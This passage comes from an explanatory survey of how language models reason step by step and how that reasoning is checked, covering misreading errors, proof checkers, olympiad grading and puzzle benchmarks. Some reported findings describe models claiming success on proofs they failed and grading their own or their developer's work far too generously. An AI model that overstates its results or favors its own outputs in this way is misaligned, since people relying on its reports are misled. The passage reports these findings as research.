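To explain why the benefit would stop at mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues divided the work of solving a formal problem into planning, where the model turns the question into equations or logical statements, and execution, where it computes the answer from them. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney estimates that 48 people attended an event, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the actual number is 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. A model that plans to take 20% off Courtney's figure will get the wrong answer, 48 × 0.8 = 38.4, even if it executes the multiplication correctly.

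The study separated planning from execution by having models first write a formal plan, as a Python program for math problems or as logical statements for deduction problems. The models then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step. On many datasets, they did noticeably worse when they answered immediately, so having a plan accounted for only part of the gain from chain of thought. Strong results required the model to write out the execution too, especially on problems with a lot of calculation. In most cases, having an outside program execute the plan worked better still.

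This helps to explain the results on common sense questions, which have little to execute. It also suggests that written steps should help least with misreading, because that error occurs at the planning stage. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared overall accuracy between conditions and did not sort the wrong answers by cause. Writing a plan as a Python program is also a different task from writing it in English, and some models may be better at one than the other.

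### The misreadings that remain

Studies that sort wrong answers by type mostly find that misreading is the most common error. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM wrote with a chain of thought. They counted 20 misreadings, 18 solutions with one step missing and 7 other errors, such as invented facts or endless repetition. In one problem, Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model must find how long the return takes. It multiplied 3 hours by 6 miles per hour and answered 18, which is a distance. Tom sailed 30 miles out, so the return takes 5 hours.

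The 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved this problem and fixed a substantial share of the errors in each group. The test favored the larger model, however, because Wei and colleagues chose the 45 problems from those the smaller model had failed. It could not detect problems that the smaller model solved and the larger one got wrong.

If misreadings are the biggest remaining problem, the obvious thing to try is a prompt that makes the model read more carefully. The Plan-and-Solve prompt of Wang and colleagues begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan". A more detailed version also has the model list the relevant variables and pay attention to its calculations. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-3 made on the same 100 GSM8K problems with each prompt:

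| Prompt | Wrong answers | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| Detailed Plan-and-Solve | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

The detailed prompt eliminated seven errors, but none were misreadings, so telling the model to understand the problem evidently did not make it do so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that misreadings remain. A test of only 100 problems could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points, but it would probably have shown a large one.

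Zhong and colleagues went further and made reading the problem a separate task. Their method uses three prompts, one for each stage. The model first extracts the core question, then lists the information needed to answer it. Finally, it receives the original problem with both outputs and solves it step by step. The idea is that irrelevant details distract models, as they distract some children and adults in psychological studies.

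Across six sets of arithmetic problems, the method raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 80.9% with "Let's think step by step" to 84.9%. It raised GPT-4's average from 90.6% to 92.9%, and GPT-4 reached 97.1% on GSM8K. Some of the gain may come from more computation. When Zhong and colleagues took a vote over ten chains for each method, GPT-3.5's gain over step-by-step prompting on GSM8K shrank from 3.4 points to 2.2. But a version that puts all three stages into one prompt did about as well as the full method, so three separate calls to the model aren't necessary.

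In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues found better evidence that the extracts themselves matter. They kept GPT-3.5 as the solver and changed which model wrote the extracts. GPT-3.5 did better with extracts from GPT-4 than with its own, and worse with extracts from a Llama 2 model. GPT-4 probably understood the problems better. It may also have done some of the solving while picking out the relevant information, since the choice of facts can reveal the method.

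Zhong and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's error labels by hand for three datasets. In their sample of 300 GSM8K problems, the hand count of misreadings fell from 64 with the ordinary prompt to 39 with the new one. This is the most encouraging result in the literature on misreading, but the true reduction is probably a good deal smaller, because the overall error rate fell more in the sample than on the full benchmark. It fell from 27% (82 wrong answers) to 15% (44) in the sample, but only from 21% to 18% on all 1,319 problems.

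Even in that sample, the method reduced calculation errors and missing steps proportionally more than the misreadings it was aimed at. By the hand count, calculation errors fell from 6 to 2 and missing steps from 12 to 3, while misreadings rose from 78% to 89% of the wrong answers. The results were better on the other two datasets, where misreadings fell from 24 to 7 on MultiArith and from 31 to 5 on the coin problems. Those problems follow a few simple patterns, so there is less to misunderstand once the model has picked out the relevant facts.

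### Harder problems made from easy ones

GSM8K had become too easy for the best models by late 2024. *Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) made it harder by chaining its problems together with conditions. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 7 and she sells the rest for $2 each. Three times a week, James runs 3 sprints of 60 meters if Janet makes $16 a day, and 2 otherwise. The question is how far he runs in a week. Janet makes $18, so the condition is false and James runs 360 meters. Backward chains put the condition before the information needed to evaluate it.

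These are some of the results, for chains of different lengths:

| Model | 1 problem | 2, forward | 10, forward | 2, backward | 10, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.6% | 28.0% | 15.6% | 87.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 96.0% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

The difficulty of these chains must lie largely in connecting the problems to one another, because the number of problems alone can't explain the results. If GPT-4o solved each of ten problems with its usual 97.1% accuracy and made no other errors, it would complete about 75% of the chains. It completed 50% of the forward chains and 5.5% of the backward ones.

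Some of the figures still look suspicious. Adding one problem in a forward chain lowered Claude's score from 98.6% to 28%, but Claude scored 87.9% on the backward version. The scoring program looked for the answer to every intermediate problem, so it could mark a correct response wrong if the model had shown that a condition was false without stating the exact number. Miner and colleagues found only a few such cases among the errors they checked, all of which came from GPT-4o and o1-preview.

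Miner and colleagues sorted 40 wrong answers by hand for each of the two models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Misreadings were the largest group, and there were no calculation errors. In a typical misreading, the model took a condition such as "if it is true there are 17 ripe oranges" as a statement that there were 17, then worked backwards to make the rest of the problem fit. GPT-4o's errors were mainly misreadings, while o1-preview's were more varied and included following the wrong branch after solving a problem correctly. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o often misunderstood a problem too early to make any other kind of mistake.

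That is plausible, but 40 answers per model is a small sample, and Miner and colleagues sorted the answers into categories they devised themselves. The experiment shows that misreadings persist when models write out their steps on harder problems. Because it had no direct-answering condition, it doesn't show how many more misreadings there would have been without the steps.

### Step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

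Comparing a model with and without written steps has become harder since 2022, because models increasingly write steps without being asked. Sprague and colleagues had to tell their models to answer immediately, then checked where in the output the answer appeared. The usual comparison, with and without "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, doesn't work for reasoning models, because they reason at length in both conditions.

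The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report* on chain of thought (2025) measured the effect of asking models to reason step by step. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and responded more slowly. Non-reasoning models improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Other researchers have found tasks on which written steps lower accuracy.

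Switching a model's internal reasoning on and off is a better test of written steps than changing the prompt. When Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the larger problems, its accuracy was near perfect with reasoning on and at chance with it off. For a model like this, written steps still matter a great deal on problems that require them, though prompting for them is now mostly redundant.

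Tomlinson and colleagues' unambiguous tasks tested execution much more than understanding. Also, unlike the models in the 2022 experiments, reasoning models learn in training to rely on a long chain of thought, and they may do worse without it than equally capable models trained to answer directly. The gap in performance with reasoning on and off could therefore overstate how much the steps add.

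## Step-by-step checks of logical validity

A model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument, as LaMDA did in the penguin problem. To find out whether an argument is valid, an auditor splits the chain of thought into separate statements, checks whether each one follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and marks the first that does not.

The first invalid step matters most because later steps can follow logically from a mistake. Here is a faulty solution to the seating puzzle: "Ana is not in seat 1. So she is in seat 2. Ben sits to the left of Cleo, so Ben is in seat 1 and Cleo is in seat 3." The second sentence doesn't follow, since Ana could be in seat 3, but the last sentence is valid if Ana is in seat 2. An auditor who scored each sentence separately would find only one error, even though the whole answer depends on it.

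Auditors also have to decide whether to check the reasons or only the statements. For example, the argument that reverses clue 3 to put Ben in seat 1 gives a bad reason, but Ben's position does follow from clues 1 and 2. A program that tests only whether each statement follows from everything given would pass this step, but a careful human reader would reject it.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

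Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, automated step-by-step checking for a very simple kind of logic. Their program, PrOntoQA, generates an ontology (a small hierarchy of categories and their properties) and writes it out as rules. Many categories have made-up names such as "wumpus", so that a model can't answer from memory. Every proof uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "All cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". Because the program builds its sentences from a small grammar, it can also translate a model's sentences back into logic and check whether each one follows from the statements before it.

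In September 2022, Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 on proofs of one, three or five steps, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Only the strongest version did better than chance. On the five-step problems with invented names, about 93% of its steps strictly followed the rule and about 6% were invalid. But when the rules appeared in the reverse of their order in the proof, the model's accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance.

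The main trouble was choosing between valid steps. One of Saparov and He's examples uses real animals. Its rules include that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, mammals are vertebrates and vertebrates are animals. Fae is a cat, and the model must decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The proof takes two steps: Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous. After the first step, however, the rule about mammals applies too, and a model that picks it might continue like this:

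| Step | Does it follow? | Is it part of the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore | Yes | Yes |
| Fae is a mammal | Yes | No |
| Fae is a vertebrate | Yes | No |
| Fae is an animal | Yes | No |
| Fae is herbivorous, so the answer is "false" | No | No |

Checking only validity would place the first error in the last row, but the model went wrong earlier, at "Fae is a mammal". Saparov and He therefore also recorded the first step that departed from the correct proof. In the strongest model's failed proofs, this step was far more often valid but unhelpful than invalid. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong by taking an invalid step or skipping a step. The strongest model sometimes returned to the correct proof, but the longer it had been away from it, the less likely it was to return. The pattern persisted when Saparov and He used self-consistency voting, and when their worked examples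 showed a search backtracking from dead ends.

Saparov and He also found that, across their 48 experiments, the models' accuracy on answers closely tracked their accuracy on proofs, provided that a proof could skip steps or combine two rules into one. This supports using final answers to compare average proof accuracy, but a correct answer doesn't show that a particular argument is valid. A proof could also count as correct with an invalid step in it, as long as other steps connected the premises to the conclusion. The proofs were short and used one rule of inference, so the result may not carry over to harder arguments.

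### Finding the unstated premises

PrOntoQA's parser can read only sentences from its own grammar. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, built a checker for ordinary prose that uses a language model as the translator. VeriCoT keeps a list, F, of everything established so far. For each new step, the language model writes a formula, S, in first-order logic, which can express claims about all members of a group. A solver then compares S with the list:

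- If F ⊨ S, meaning that S must be true whenever everything in F is true, the step passes and S joins the list.
- If F ⊨ ¬S, the step contradicts the list and fails.
- If neither holds, the language model proposes a missing premise, P, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. P has to be consistent with F. If F and P together entail S, the step passes and both join the list. Otherwise the step is "ungrounded" and fails.

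A step also fails if the language model can't translate it, and a chain passes only if all its steps do.

In one example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his father Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain of thought includes "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, because no premise yet connects birth years with ages. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. It also finds a premise in the source document that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. A reader can then inspect each premise the argument relies on.

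Feng, Weir and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about ages. That seems mistaken, since a 14-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18. The claim goes beyond the evidence without contradicting it, so a correct check should label it ungrounded.

They tested VeriCoT on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The figures for chains that failed follow from the others:

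| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed | Correct answers, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is a strong sign that the answer is right on the rule puzzles, but a very weak one on biomedical questions, where most chains failed yet led to correct answers almost as often as the chains that passed. The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step, which may mean that Claude's step went beyond the evidence or only that VeriCoT didn't find the right premise. Without the search for premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed on any of the three datasets, so an ordinary chain of thought rarely contains a complete argument.

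The correct-answer columns also don't measure how well VeriCoT detects invalid arguments, because they are based on whether final answers are correct. A better test would compare its verdicts with those of logicians who had read the same chains. Even when the solver's verdict is correct, it applies only to the formulas, and the translation into formulas can be wrong.

### Errors in long chains

Reasoning models write much longer chains, in which they often drop one approach and try another. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 of these chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and two other models. The average chain had 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. People with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors, and the researchers then asked a range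 of language models to find them.

GPT-4 Turbo did best, finding on average 57% of the faulty sections in a chain, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 40.8%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 27.0%, below the much cheaper GPT-4o mini at 37.8%. Scores dropped as the chains got longer. None of these models came close to catching nine errors out of ten, as the model did in the earlier illustration of how checking can rescue a long chain.

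Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategic errors. This fits Saparov and He's finding, since a poor approach can consist entirely of steps that look fine individually. Models also had more difficulty checking their own work. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, which suggests that it is better to have a second model check an argument than the one that wrote it.

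These results don't show how often reasoning models make mistakes, because He and colleagues deliberately selected chains likely to contain them. A faulty section doesn't necessarily ruin the argument if the model later notices the problem and starts again, but about 68% of the models' attempts to reconsider their work were useless. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones may well find more errors.

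### Proofs graded by people

By early 2025, reasoning models did as well as top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could also write valid proofs. The researchers used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of their release so that the solutions could not be in the models' training data. Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had all been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

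| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |
| Five other models | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Of the four models that scored above 5%, only Gemini was released before the problems were, so the other three may have had some help from published solutions. The judges also knew more about which model had written these later solutions than they had in the first round.

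The judges recorded the first error in each failed proof. The most common kind was flawed logic, including unjustified leaps and essential steps that a model dismissed as "trivial". Models also checked a pattern on a few small numbers, then asserted that it always held. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. In two attempts at one problem, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

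Petrov and colleagues suspect that training on final answers is partly to blame. Developers usually have models put the answer in a box so that a program can find it and assign the reward. One problem was to find every whole number with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, then boxed only the number 2.

The researchers also had models grade the same proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, while the human judges gave them 0.9. The newer o4-mini's marks were much closer to the human marks overall, but it favored solutions from OpenAI's models, including its own. In 2025, grading a proof in ordinary language reliably still required a mathematician.

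Later models quickly overtook these scores. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. It solved five of the six problems in plain text, without internet access or tools, under the same time limits as the contestants. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former IMO winners independently graded the proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement that a version of Gemini had "officially" reached the gold-medal standard at the same competition. The IMO and the USA olympiad set different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a rise from 30% to 83% is too large to attribute to the choice of exam.

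### Proofs checked by a computer

By 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on research problems, which have no marking scheme. In February it published attempts at ten of these in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and wrote that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts are in short supply, and in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said "you can't hire enough humans to grade" the long proofs that a model would produce in training, according to The Decoder.

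The alternative is to write the proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses, and have a program check it. OpenAI did this for ten results released in August 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks a gap to be filled in later. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, it again supplied a Lean version, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

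OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was much larger and only partly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

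OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours later, as Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. As in the seating puzzle, but on a larger scale, later conclusions depended on one early mistake. Lean would normally stop at such an error because the next line would no longer follow.

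Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first. That would have spared other mathematicians much work, though it would have delayed more than half of the main results.

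Even a complete Lean proof needs some human review. Lean confirms that the formal statement follows, but a person has to check that it matches the manuscript's claim. The written proof can also contain a mistake that the Lean proof doesn't. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal check can't establish that a result is new or important.

### Validity and the source of the answer

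A step-by-step check covers only the written reasoning, so it can't show that this reasoning produced the answer. Saparov and He found that the strongest model did much better with categories and rules that match the real world than with invented names. Going from three steps to five also no longer reduced its performance, as it had with invented names. They concluded that the model was using what it already knew to skip steps. If such a model writes a valid two-step proof that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, it may still have answered from its knowledge of cats.

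VeriCoT's results also show that a model's written argument and its answer can be only loosely connected. Feng, Weir and colleagues sent the failed chains back to Claude with an explanation of what was wrong and asked it to revise them. The share of chains that the solver could verify rose from 45% to 60% on the rule puzzles, from 25% to 33% on biomedicine and from 15% to 25% on tax law, but overall accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each.

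This limit hardly matters for a theorem, because a valid proof is just as good however the model reached it. It matters more in a case like Charlie's, where an official could check every step of the argument that Charlie qualifies for the benefit and still not know whether the model had relied on those steps, or whether it would apply the same rule to the next applicant.

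## Puzzle tests of constraint satisfaction at rising difficulty

The answer to a logic puzzle is much easier to check than an argument, because a short program can test it against the rules. Another program can generate new puzzles of any size, so memorized answers are of little help. The rules stay the same as the puzzles grow, so researchers can see roughly at what size a model starts to break them.

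Models may do well on ordinary benchmarks because they have memorized the problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, possibly because they had seen the 2024 problems in training. *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier paper by Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues, tested for memorization by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems while keeping their structure. Another version added an irrelevant clause. Models from 2024 lost accuracy on both versions, especially the second. Puzzle generators also vary how much reasoning a problem needs.

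### Grid puzzles

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 puzzles about houses in a row. Each puzzle has N houses and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one for each house. There are N! ways to assign one attribute's values to the houses, and each attribute can vary independently, so the number of possible arrangements is

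(N!)^M

A puzzle with 5 houses and 6 attributes has (5!)⁶ = 120⁶, or about 3 trillion, possible arrangements. The puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cleo has three places and one attribute, so it has only 3! = 6.

The generator fills in a grid at random and lists the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues for as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. There are 40 puzzles at each of 25 sizes, from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, and a model has to fill in every cell correctly to get credit. All the models had to write out their reasoning. These are some of the scores, grouped by the number of possible arrangements:

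| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
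| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

OpenAI's o1 had a small advantage because the researchers ran it three times and took the best result. Even so, the two reasoning models did far better than the others on puzzles with more than a thousand possible arrangements. Larger models did better mainly on the small puzzles. The largest Llama model has almost six times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter one, but it did no better on puzzles with over a million arrangements.

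Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle. At least one attempt was right on 69.1% of the puzzles, though on only 7% of the largest. Choosing among the attempts by majority vote scored about 38%, and choosing with a separate model trained to rate answers scored 34%. In principle, a program could find a correct attempt by checking each one against the clues, because only the unique solution meets them all. But someone would first have to formalize the clues, and a solver could then find the answer without the 128 attempts.

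Longer chains of thought made a bigger difference. The o1-preview model, an early version of o1, wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by counting how often the Z3 solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 of these conflicts, o1-preview wrote around 400 tokens per conflict. Beyond about 30 conflicts, its chains stopped getting longer, which may be why it solved only 17% of the largest puzzles. OpenAI also trained o1-preview differently from GPT-4o, so longer chains may not explain the whole gap.

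Specialized training hasn't removed the effect of puzzle size. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a model trained with a solver's feedback on its individual steps, but the model's errors on ZebraLogic still rise sharply as the puzzles grow. In one wrong answer, houses 1 and 2 both had a cat, a mother called Holly and a child called Alice, although the puzzle allows each value only once. Each entry looked plausible by itself.

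### Listing the constraints in the prompt

When a model's answer breaks a puzzle's rules, one easy fix to try is reminding the model of the rules and telling it to check them. Lin and colleagues tested a similar prompt, which told GPT-4o that its answer might be wrong and asked it to find and correct any mistakes. Its score rose from 31.7% to 33.0% after one round, then fell to 32.1% after a second.

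Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, got a much larger gain on the N-Queens problem, where the goal is to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. They tested seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. The models averaged 37.4% with a minimal prompt and 90.0% with one that stated the three constraints. The smallest model improved most, from 24.3% to 83.8%.

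However, the longer prompt also told the model to check each candidate column against every queen on the board, specified an output format and included worked examples. Since these changed along with the list of constraints, the comparison can't show how much the list contributed. Xu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their method to see which ones mattered, and found that repeated checking contributed most. But that result concerns their full system, which has separate agents for proposing steps, checking them and deciding when to backtrack, along with extra training. That system raised average accuracy across 86 tasks from 26.8% to 93.8%.

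The queens task is also easier than it sounds. All but one of the queens were already on the board, and the model only had to name the column for the last one. Since no two queens can share a column, only one column is free, and the puzzles are generated so that this column always works, which makes checking the diagonals unnecessary. For example, if the first three queens on a 4 × 4 board are in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last must go in column 3. The better prompt may have worked mainly by getting models to go through the occupied columns before answering, which is easier than finding an arrangement on an empty board.

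### Block stacking

In a planning puzzle, every move has to follow the rules and the last one has to reach the goal. The standard example is Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one uncovered block at a time. The solver can always use the simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. The method is the same for any number of blocks, so Blocksworld is a good test of whether worked examples teach a model a procedure or only how to handle similar cases.

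*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) reports such a test on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The prompts ranged from fairly general ones to ones written for a narrow class of problems, and chain of thought made a meaningful difference only on "the narrowest problem distributions". If the models had learned the general method, they should have been able to apply it more widely, so they seem to have mostly imitated the examples.

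PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It also has disguised versions, which replace the usual words with misleading words or random strings but leave the logic unchanged. Changing the words does not affect a conventional planning program, but early results show that it affects language models. In an updated version of *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words and 2% of those with random strings. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without reasoning training, scored 62.6% on the undisguised problems.

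Reasoning models did considerably better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings. So it could solve many problems without familiar words, but it still depended on them a good deal. Its accuracy also fell quickly on another 110 problems that were undisguised but harder.

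### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument about these limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles and compared two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that don't write a long chain of thought. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

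Two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, caused most of the difficulties. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

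Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, models without long chains of thought did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the reasoning models started writing less as the puzzles got harder, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

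#### Impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) correctly objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, so models were marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those puzzles. They maintain that their conclusion stands because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

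That failure was real, but it depended on the model. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, which is enough to get at most three pairs across, or when the boat held four, even with 100 pairs. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder.

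In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back to fetch the next, so the model only has to repeat a routine. A boat for three rules out that routine and leaves few safe moves, so the number of people is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

#### Output limits

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or cut their answers short to avoid doing so. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). Scores above 12 disks therefore don't measure reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. But models were already failing at 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models cut their answers short, citing outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too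 long.

Most of these failures didn't happen because the models stopped early. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error on the 8-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, none of which cut its answer short.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, although it never had to write a long answer. This version may be harder in one respect, since the model has to work out its place in the solution again at each request. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled with as few as 4 disks and often moved the same disks back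 and forth without making progress.

Part of the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi comes from accumulating errors, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 86% of 5-disk puzzles but only 28% with 8 disks and under 1% with 10.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain why models fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, because the first mistake would then tend to come at about the same move in any long solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice caused the failures by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then failed slightly earlier, at 8 disks instead of 9.

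#### Writing code instead

In one test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen cautions that he couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Both sides make reasonable arguments, and their findings are compatible. The models could produce the method but couldn't carry it out reliably without tools, even when the prompt spelled it out. That is a good argument for letting them use tools on this kind of problem, but weak evidence that tools would help with unfamiliar puzzles, where a model would have to work out the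 program for itself.

Lawsen also noted that the prompt for the block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the grading program accepted any valid one. Models may therefore have attempted a harder task than the one they were graded on. This makes the block-stacking scores hard to interpret but doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

The drop in effort on the hardest puzzles remains the least settled of the Apple findings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini wrote less per request once the puzzles were too hard for it. They point out that total token counts are misleading, because an attempt that fails early ends early. They interpret the drop per request as a sign that the model recognizes a hopeless task, whereas Shojaee and colleagues see a limit on how well reasoning can scale. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations.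 The pattern isn't universal, since effort stayed high in the experiment with two copies of Gemini even when they made no progress.

### Results from newer models

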